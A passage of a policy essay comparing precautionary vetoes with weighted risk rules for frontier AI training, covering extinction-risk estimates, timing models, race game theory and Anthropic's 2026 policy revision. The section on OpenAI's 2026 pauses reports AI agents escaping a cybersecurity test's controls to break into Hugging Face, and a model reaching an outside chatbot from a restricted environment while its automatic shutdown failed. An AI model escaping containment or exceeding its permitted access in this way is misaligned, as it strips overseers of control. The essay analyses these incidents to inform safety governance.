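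Some philosophers therefore place more hope in an accident that shocks the public into supporting a ban. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept safety rules weak for this purpose would use the victims as a means to an end. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change public opinion but still leave enough survivors to respond.

The weighted rule depends much less on how people group the decisions. The 100 guarded runs would yield about $170 trillion after the cost of the safety measures, against an expected loss of about $80 trillion. The rule approves each run and also the whole series. But approving the series means accepting a 1% chance of extinction, or 80 million expected deaths. Someone who finds that unacceptable needs a limit on the total risk, whichever rule they use for single runs.

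### Threats that no single project creates

Adding up the risks of training runs still misses dangers that arise from how people use ordinary AI systems. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is that a sudden, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over, causes extinction or permanent decline. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

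Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which personalised propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible and criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch people so closely that they censor themselves. Society might manage any one of these problems alone, but together they worsen one another, much as individually minor emissions of greenhouse gases add up to dangerous climate change.

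Vredenburgh compares this kind of danger to a financial crisis. For years, banks held less and less cash but seemed healthy because they could borrow from one another. Few failures occurred, so there was little to prompt stricter rules before the whole system became fragile. An AI collapse could also come without useful warning. Central banks now test how well banks would withstand a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh thinks researchers should develop similar tests for societies that depend on AI.

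A veto on single projects can stop a decisive threat if regulators recognise the dangerous project in time. It would do little about the world of 2040, where no product threatens extinction by itself. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would prohibit large training runs but let people keep using existing models, which could still spread propaganda and replace workers. Lowering the limit on computation would not solve this unless governments also restricted how people used the models.

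The case that accumulated harms could be existential is weaker. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and dictatorships, so anyone who predicts permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would fail this time. Kasirzadeh's scenario describes a possible route to disaster but doesn't include an estimate of how likely it is. Under the weighted rule, regulators have a reason to act without settling whether humanity would recover, since unemployment and attacks on power grids count as harms either way. Regulators would still underestimate the danger if they assessed each product separately and ignored how the products make one another more harmful.

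### What experts estimate

The best-known figures come from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own survey explains that it asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four wordings. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This partly answers critics who blamed the result on the wording of the questions. But consistent answers show only that the researchers have stable opinions, which may still rest on very little evidence.

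Several people gave stronger warnings in 2026. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade in September, after a colleague resigned and accused Anthropic of reckless development (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). A regulator could not apply a 0.05% limit to that statement, because "meaningful" might mean 1% or 40%.

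*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is important evidence of what researchers want, but weaker evidence of how likely extinction is, since someone might want a slowdown because of a 1% risk, a 30% risk or the effect on jobs.

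The researchers' median forecast of 5% also covers all future AI, but a regulator has to judge one run at a time. If the danger were spread evenly over 100 runs, each would carry a risk of about 0.051%, just above the 0.05% limit. Over 1,000 runs, each would carry about 0.005%, so a regulator who accepted the median could approve every run and leave humanity with a 5% chance of extinction. The danger is unlikely to be spread evenly, though, because a run that produced superintelligence would probably carry far more of it than the others.

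### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that regulators of frontier AI face a more fundamental problem than a lack of data, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. A regulator assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to detect it. They argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning when people cannot describe the events they are meant to apply to.

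If they are right, a figure like 5% summarizes how worried researchers feel, and comparing it with a limit of 0.05% gives a false impression of precision. The argument applies equally to optimistic figures, because a developer who reports a 0.01% risk has also left out the disasters that nobody has thought of.

Carpenter and colleagues would still use numerical estimates. They propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible disasters and a separate group of insurance specialists estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, with the street corner, quantity of explosive and wind direction all specified. Repeating the process would identify more dangers that no one had imagined before. It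 could also reduce exaggerated fears, because a story that sounds frightening in outline may look much less plausible once someone fills in the steps.

Regulators could test whether a threat is credible by requiring an account of how a particular system might cause extinction, detailed enough for independent specialists to assess. This would be a better test than asking whether the threat feels realistic. It would probably work less well for extinction than for recoverable disasters, because insurers improve their estimates by comparing them with later losses, and nobody could do that after an extinction. A superintelligence might also act in ways that no human author had imagined, so failing to write a convincing scenario would be weak evidence of safety.

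### Deciding with a very wide range

Suppose experts can agree only that the unguarded run's chance of causing extinction lies between 0.001% and 10%, the same range Hopster uses to compare the methods. Some supporters of cost-benefit analysis would use the most plausible value in their calculation. Hopster thinks precaution should use the top of the realistic range, and compares relying on the most probable outcome to refusing fire insurance in an area where wildfires are becoming more common.

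If the safety measure removes 90% of the risk, the guarded run's range is 0.0001% to 1%, and an assumed best guess of 0.1% falls to 0.01%. The table also shows the average of each range, counting every value in it as equally likely.

| Rule | Figure used, without and with the measure | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto on any possibility | Anything above zero | Refuses | Refuses |
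| Veto above 0.05% | Top of the range: 10% and 1% | Refuses | Refuses |
| Veto above 0.05% | Best guess: 0.1% and 0.01% | Refuses | Allows |
| Weighted rule | Best guess: 0.1% and 0.01% | Refuses | Allows |
| Weighted rule | Average: about 5% and 0.5% | Refuses | Refuses |

The regulator refuses the unguarded run under every method. For the guarded run, the decision depends more on which figure from the range the regulator uses than on whether it applies a veto or weighs. A regulator who weighs should normally use an average, because a best guess leaves out the high values that account for most of the expected loss. The weighted rule is then stricter than a veto based on the best guess.

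Counting every value as equally likely is arbitrary, as Sunstein objected, and it gives the high values a lot of influence. But the result also holds under a more lenient assumption. If the risk is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from 0.0001% to 1% (0.0001% to 0.001%, 0.001% to 0.01%, and so on), the guarded run's average risk is about 0.11%, still five times its break-even risk of 0.021%.

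Using the top of the range has a different weakness, because one very pessimistic expert can raise it. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of answers ranged as high as 70%. Regulators would have to decide which estimates are realistic enough to count, and that choice would largely determine whether the veto applied.

The two rules also differ in how a developer could overturn a refusal. With an average risk of 0.11%, the weighted rule would approve the guarded run if its benefits rose from $2 trillion to more than about $9 trillion. Under a veto that uses the top of the range, the developer would need evidence that lowered the top from 1% to below 0.05%.

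## When stopping AI carries risks of its own

In the numerical example, not training the model has so far carried no risk. In reality, some people would die without medicines that a stronger model might have helped discover, and humanity would still face pandemics and war. A rule that protects people from AI also has to deal with these dangers.

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers a strong rule that requires strict regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He complains that such a rule gives no guidance because, if applied evenly, it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Long drug trials protect patients from dangerous medicines but deprive others of medicines that would have saved them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. US regulators worried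 that the cost of a strict limit on arsenic in public water would drive people to private wells, which have high levels of contamination.

Regulation can cause deaths by making people poorer, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites a careful estimate of one extra death for every $15 million that a regulation costs. At that rate, giving up the example run's $2 trillion would cause about 130,000 deaths. That is far fewer than the 8 million deaths expected from the unguarded run, but a rule against any risk of death would forbid both the run and the decision to give it up.

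Sunstein thinks the rule often seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Deaths caused by a cure arriving ten years late are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients who will die.

A veto limited to extinction avoids most of this difficulty. The 130,000 deaths are a serious harm, but they do not trigger the veto, so halting is still allowed. The difficulty returns if halting could also lead to extinction.

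### Manson's catastrophe principle

Neil Manson showed how a rule against catastrophe can forbid the remedy it requires. As Turner and Hartzell explain, his "catastrophe principle" requires a remedy whenever an activity might, for all anyone knows, cause a catastrophe. Pascal's wager has the same structure, because Pascal treats the mere possibility of eternal punishment as reason enough to believe in God. Critics reply that there might equally be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Manson answers the catastrophe principle in the same way. For all anyone knows, a ban on AI could start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, so the principle would forbid the ban as well.

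Turner and Hartzell think this objection defeats only the version of precaution that demands the least evidence. The Wingspread statement seems to escape it, but they find the statement too vague to establish who must take precautions or how much precaution is enough, and they conclude that making such a rule more precise always makes it less plausible. They add that people who do not understand how an activity causes harm will struggle to tell which precaution would prevent it.

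Their pessimism seems excessive when applied to a veto on AI. A rule that requires a credible account of how a system could cause extinction is fairly precise, and it lets regulators ignore a war invented for the sake of argument. But Manson's objection still applies when the remedy also poses a credible danger.

### Existential risk on both sides

Suppose the unguarded run adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Halting it leaves in place a 0.2-point risk of extinction from pandemics or war that the model would have removed by helping people prevent them. A strict veto forbids both running and halting, because either could end in extinction.

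A defender could limit the veto to dangers that people create, so that one option, halting, remains allowed because it only leaves existing dangers in place. But halting would lead to 8 million more expected deaths than the run would. Peterson's version of the veto still forbids halting, because halting also has a non-zero probability of disaster.

Alternatively, regulators could replace the veto with an instruction to minimise total existential risk. The table adds the guarded run and a hypothetical programme of vaccines and disease monitoring that would reduce the other dangers without using the new model.

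| Option | Risk from AI | Other risk | Total | Strict veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train without the safety measure | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | Refuses |
| Train with the safety measure | 0.01% | 0% | 0.01% | Refuses |
| Halt | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | Refuses |
| Halt and fund other protection | 0% | 0.05% | 0.05% | Refuses |

The new rule selects the guarded run. If the safety measure did not exist, the rule would select the halt with other protection. It always gives an answer, because at least one option must have the lowest total.

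But supporters of the veto give up a good deal. Regulators must now compare probabilities, and they may risk humanity's existence whenever this lowers the total risk, which Jonas ruled out even for a leader trying to save a nation. Halting is also no longer always permitted, because the rule requires training if it has the lowest total risk, even if most people object.

Like the veto, the rule gives no weight to ordinary benefits. It would require giving up the run's entire $2 trillion in benefits to avoid 0.0001 percentage points of extinction risk, a reduction worth $8 billion under the weighted rule.

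In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) compares the risk from deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, with the risk from other causes over time. Waiting gives safety researchers more time but leaves humanity exposed to those other risks. In the model, the best time to deploy is when another year of research would reduce the AI risk by no more than that year's risk from other causes.

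For example, suppose the AI risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, while other dangers, which AI would eliminate, carry a 0.1% risk each year. Society should then wait 16 years. By that time the AI risk is about 0.9% and the other dangers have added about 1.6%, for a total of 2.5%, half the risk of deploying immediately. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

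### The case for speed from people now alive

Waiting also prolongs dangers other than extinction. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

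Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

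Few people face a choice between launching today and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. In his basic model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people continue to die at a constant rate. These are the delays that maximise life expectancy:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
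| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if research reduces the risk very slowly, unless the risk is extreme, and it soon becomes unnecessary if research reduces the risk very quickly. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, roughly what the average person would lose through the chance of dying that year.

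The best delay also depends on how future years are valued. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, discounting future years by 3% makes a life of 1,400 years less attractive and changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, and each extra year matters somewhat less than the one before, the best wait falls to 4.4 years. In Jones's models, similarly, much more risk is acceptable for longer lives than for greater wealth.

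Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause before deployment is then about four months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. His rough advice is to develop the system quickly and then be prepared to pause. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the question of future generations to later work.

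*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* defends a focus on the near future for a different reason. It argues that nobody can reliably predict the distant effects of speeding up or slowing down AI, so governments should hesitate to impose large, concrete harms on living people for speculative benefits. This is a fair objection to policies justified by benefits to trillions of possible descendants. It has less force against a veto on extinction risks, because extinction would kill living people too.

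### What the life-expectancy model leaves out

Bostrom's estimate of how many people would die during a wait looks too high. If people have 40 years left on average and die at a constant rate, 2.5% of them must die each year. But about 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), which is only 0.8% of the world's population, because most people alive today are young enough to have several decades left. With a death rate of 0.8% and a risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is about 6%, rather than 19%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, but someone starting from a 20% risk would still wait several years instead of eight months.

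The model also treats extinction as no worse than the individual deaths it involves. A 20% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of a fifth of humanity, although humanity would survive the second disaster. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the launch moves from eight months to 11 years from now. By then the risk has dropped to about 6%, and people can still expect to live about 1,000 years. A fairly small concern for future generations therefore removes most of the case for hurrying.

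The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree may go too far, since it would amount to a total ban, but he considers the consent of a solid majority a reasonable minimum. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

Jan Kulveit, another critic in the online discussion, argued that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes, such as wanting the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that his analysis only helps inform it. He also described concern for existing people as one part of a more plausible moral view. His reply is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it means the calculation cannot justify a launch that most people oppose.

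Oliver Habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Under Bostrom's simplest formula, a 3% chance of success would have been enough to justify the gamble.

### Delay, narrow AI and the evidence for a rescue

People can usually reverse a delay but not extinction, which gives supporters of a halt a strong reply to the charge that stopping is also dangerous. If a pause proves unnecessary, developers can resume, though that won't bring back those who died in the meantime. Even so, a year's delay could cause at most about 62 million deaths, and only if superintelligence would have ended all deaths at once. Someone who counted every death equally and ignored future generations should still accept the delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

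A badly designed pause might leave humanity worse off. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance very suddenly once developers resumed. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on both, which should reduce this danger if governments could enforce the restrictions. A pause that bound only some developers could also let less careful rivals overtake them.

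A halt on superintelligence could preserve some of AI's benefits, since developers could keep building specialised medical systems, as MIRI's draft allows. Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence would make a longer delay worthwhile. In the scenario above, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if death rates fall to those of a healthy 20-year-old beforehand. It lengthens to 14.9 years if he also halves the discount rate to 1.5%.

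He doubts that weaker systems would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and time to reach patients. Yet in his models, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives, although its treatments would presumably need trials too. This probably overstates the advantage of superintelligence. Narrow AI may still never cure ageing, so patients could lose something important under a halt. Their loss would be the difference between what superintelligence and narrow AI could do for them, not the full benefit of AI.

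A developer who claims that a model will save humanity should also meet the same standard of evidence as a regulator who claims that it will destroy humanity. In the example, the developer would need a credible account of how pandemics or war could cause extinction, since the veto does not cover disasters that humanity could recover from. The developer would also have to show that the model would prevent such pandemics or wars. Bostrom himself warns that systems close to AGI could help people make new biological weapons or contribute to a major war, so AI might increase the dangers that the developer claims it would prevent.

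Under the rule of minimising total risk, the decision depends on how much the model would reduce other dangers. If it left them unchanged, the unguarded run would carry a total risk of 0.3%, against 0.2% for the halt, and the rule would refuse the run. If it removed half of them, the two options would tie, and if it removed more, the rule would allow the run. Regulators who tested only the evidence for AI's dangers would therefore let a developer overturn a veto with an untested claim about how much the model would reduce the others.

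### Could a permanent ban be an existential loss?

Never building a safe superintelligence might count as an existential catastrophe, since a catastrophe can be existential without killing anyone. Bostrom fears that a moratorium meant to be brief could turn into a permanent ban, because the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrived. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad control over timing. MIRI's draft would create roughly that kind of body.

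If a ban had a 1% chance of becoming permanent, and a permanent ban counted as an existential loss, the ban would carry ten times the existential risk of the unguarded run. A strict veto would then forbid the ban. But going without superintelligence probably does not belong in the same category as extinction. People could live long and good lives without it, and a later generation could lift the ban even after a century. Jonas's imperative requires that genuine human life continue, not that humanity achieve everything it could.

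The argument is more convincing if humanity needs superintelligence to survive. If other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction that only superintelligence can remove, the chance of extinction under a permanent ban passes 50% after about 700 years. This is a good reason not to make a ban permanent, but it is a reason to hurry only if a year's exposure to other dangers adds more risk than a year of safety research removes. Finke's proposed five-year limit would make a permanent ban less likely.

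### Can safety measures make a later failure worse?

Safety measures short of a halt might also backfire. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk would help her climb higher and so make the fall worse. Similarly, if AI is bound to cause an event that kills at least 10,000 people, safety measures may increase the harm by postponing the first such event until systems are more powerful.

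Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Safety depends on fallible people and institutions, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last. Even if protection usually kept up with the danger, a brief lapse could be disastrous. They give similar reasons for doubting that developers could limit the damage or learn enough from earlier failures.

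The argument is weak where a measure has a good chance of preventing failure altogether. It also holds only if an early accident would keep developers from building more powerful systems. If they resumed work after 10,000 deaths, people would still face the larger failure after suffering the smaller one. Cappelen and colleagues identify a real danger in approving ever stronger models on the grounds that each comes with a safety measure. But this danger hardly supports faster development, since a halt would keep models from getting stronger. Cappelen and colleagues also list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow.

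## Whether a veto can hold when competitors ignore it

So far, the developer in the running example has had no rivals. In practice, several companies and at least two countries are building frontier models, so a developer who refuses a dangerous run may leave it to someone less careful. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped the promise in February 2026, citing competition as the main reason.

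### A company's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards against misuse and theft, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined until it knew more.

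Anthropic's policy was to pause if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the company's description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. This was a veto that Anthropic could lift by improving its safeguards, but not on the grounds of a model's commercial value. Because a model's capabilities triggered the pause, nobody had to estimate the probability of extinction.

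The veto also had an exception. A footnote in the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception considerably, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, one of the dangerous capability levels without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments had always been conditional in principle. But they add that many people took the pause to be binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

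The policy changed what companies did. To meet level 3, Anthropic built classifiers that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development as a common feature of such policies.

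### What version 3.0 changed

In the introduction to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

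The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its level 3 protections, for example, but protecting models against theft by most state-backed hackers is now mainly a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

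Anthropic also promised to publish a new Frontier Safety Roadmap, with public goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it will assess the overall danger from its models and explain whether it believes the benefits justify that danger. The company has therefore largely replaced a categorical rule with a weighted one.

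What remains of the veto depends on competitors. Anthropic made two commitments about "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
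- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their level of protection and delay if necessary.

Anthropic also made a promise that is not limited to such models. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but it will not necessarily delay. None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to take risks is greatest.

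Anthropic released three more updates by the end of May. According to its (2026) version history, version 3.1 made it clearer that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. Version 3.2 allowed the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. None of the updates restored the general commitment to pause. The freedom to pause is not a veto, since any company has it.

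### Responsible realism or a broken promise?

Anthropic's reasoning resembles the rule of minimising total existential risk. Suppose a rival will carry out the example training run without the safety measure if a careful developer stands aside, but not if the careful developer trains first with the measure. Training first then cuts the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.01%, which means 7.2 million fewer expected deaths than if the careful developer refused on principle.

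But if the rival trains anyway, the two runs together carry a risk of about 0.11%, so the careful developer has increased the total risk. The argument for staying in the race therefore depends on whether a careful company replaces other companies' dangerous projects or makes them safer, rather than just adding another. Anthropic hopes to make them safer through safety research, example and advocacy, but does not estimate how large that effect is.

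Anthropic's other reasons would apply even without a race. It found the capability thresholds hard to use. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A veto also works badly if the company it restrains decides when it applies. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause.

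Critics can point to the timing. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to making such a case.

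Anthropic also lost some trust because of the change. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had made its promise look more binding than it was, and they understand why people might doubt its new commitments. A critic could add that a commitment was never a veto if the company abandons it when it becomes burdensome.

The critics are right that the promise was weaker than a veto, because Anthropic could rewrite it. But keeping the promise would not necessarily have made the world safer. Williams and Freund were mostly critical of the change at first but came to prefer an honest revision to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still see a loss, because a pause by a leading company would have warned governments more credibly than a Risk Report that admits an unacceptable danger and then justifies going ahead. They also argue that a company that blames a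 collective problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would apply to all frontier developers.

### The race as a game

Countries face a similar problem, and game theory can show when restraint would be in their own interest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel, FLI president Anthony Aguirre and their co-authors model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause.

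A state's expected payoff in the model is

*P*(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + *P*(lose) × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*].

Here *s* is the chance that the state avoids disaster if it wins, and *s*′ is the same chance for its rival. This chance is 100% for a state that pauses and 85% for one that races. A safe victory is worth 1, and *C* is the harm each state suffers if either one loses control of a superintelligence. *W* measures how much the winner gains at the loser's expense, from 0 to 1.

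Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything (*W* = 1). Each then has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice. If only one races, it has an 82% chance of winning when the model's measure of technological uncertainty is low (0.1). The payoffs to one state are as follows, and the rival's are the mirror image:

| Choices | Payoff if disaster costs 1 | Payoff if disaster costs 5 |
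|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| This state pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 |

If a disaster is only as bad as a safe victory is good, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a moratorium usually have in mind.

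If the loss from disaster is five times as large, a state that expects its rival to pause should pause too, because racing would reduce its payoff from 0.50 to 0.08. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race. It is stable for both states to pause or for both to race, so the result depends on whether they trust each other to pause. A promise to pause if others do can help, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each state would break it.

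### When self-interest favours a moratorium

With these assumptions, a mutual pause becomes stable when *C* is above about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each state should pause even if the other races. Both thresholds fall if winning matters less, to about 0.8 and 5.9 when *W* is 0.7 instead of 1. They also fall if states are less sure that they can build superintelligence, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

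*W* may well be below 1, since winning has its own dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators within the United States, and that China might start a preventive war before the United States gained that monopoly.

A lead can give the two states opposite incentives. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and disaster carries a penalty of 2. The leader should pause even if its rival races, but the rival should race, hoping to overtake it. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it has a clear lead fits the leader's position, but it gives trailing companies no reason to slow down.

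The model is more favourable to pausing than it first appears, because it assumes that two states that pause each still have an even chance of winning and that the resulting superintelligence is certain to be safe. This describes slow, flawless development better than a halt. Suppose instead that a state that pauses builds nothing. If its rival races, there is a 15% chance of disaster whether or not the state joins, because in the model the danger depends only on how careful the winner is. Joining would then add no danger and would give the state a chance of winning, so it should never pause alone, however terrible the disaster. In reality, a second racer would probably add some danger by putting the first under more pressure. A mutual halt would still be stable if *C* were above about 5.7.

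The 15% risk is also an assumption, based partly on surveys of AI researchers. The model has only two players, who choose once, and it treats each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues expect that a moratorium would be harder to sustain with more states.

The researchers argue that governments increasingly recognise the harm that losing control of AI would cause, citing the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and in February 2026 Anthropic observed that policy had since shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, the researchers concede that the major powers still seem to think racing is worth the risk, and that problems of trust and verification could prevent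 a moratorium even if both sides wanted one. Their result shows that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, but does not establish that it does so today.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. In July, its agents escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human guidance.

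| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra | A research model that reached an outside chatbot from a restricted environment on 20 September |
| Work stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Grounds for resuming | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Repairs, further adversarial testing and a ban on internet access |

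In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it would keep its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It admitted that the security work had caused great cost and delay, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

A rule written in advance probably helped. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity and described stronger safeguards for its release. The model was on the market by 11 September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's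 being responsible*). The framework delayed a dangerous model until OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough, but it did not keep the model off the market.

The September incident also exposed a weakness in the automatic shutdown. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided to start a new run rather than resume training that model.

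A few days later the company also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told Beaumont that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). On 23 October the company announced that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

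These pauses show that a leading company can stop without its competitors' agreement, which counts against the claim that competition makes every unilateral pause impossible. But the August pause lasted two weeks and the September one about a month at most, and both followed failures that OpenAI had already seen. A veto on an existential threat would have to work before the failure and might last for years. OpenAI also decided for itself when the danger had passed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing it. The company still treats a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence, as an aspiration.

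Anthropic did not join OpenAI's August pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it maintained that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. If a rival does not follow, a company can probably withstand a two-week pause, but it could lose its place among the leading developers if it pauses for two years.

### Weighing under competition

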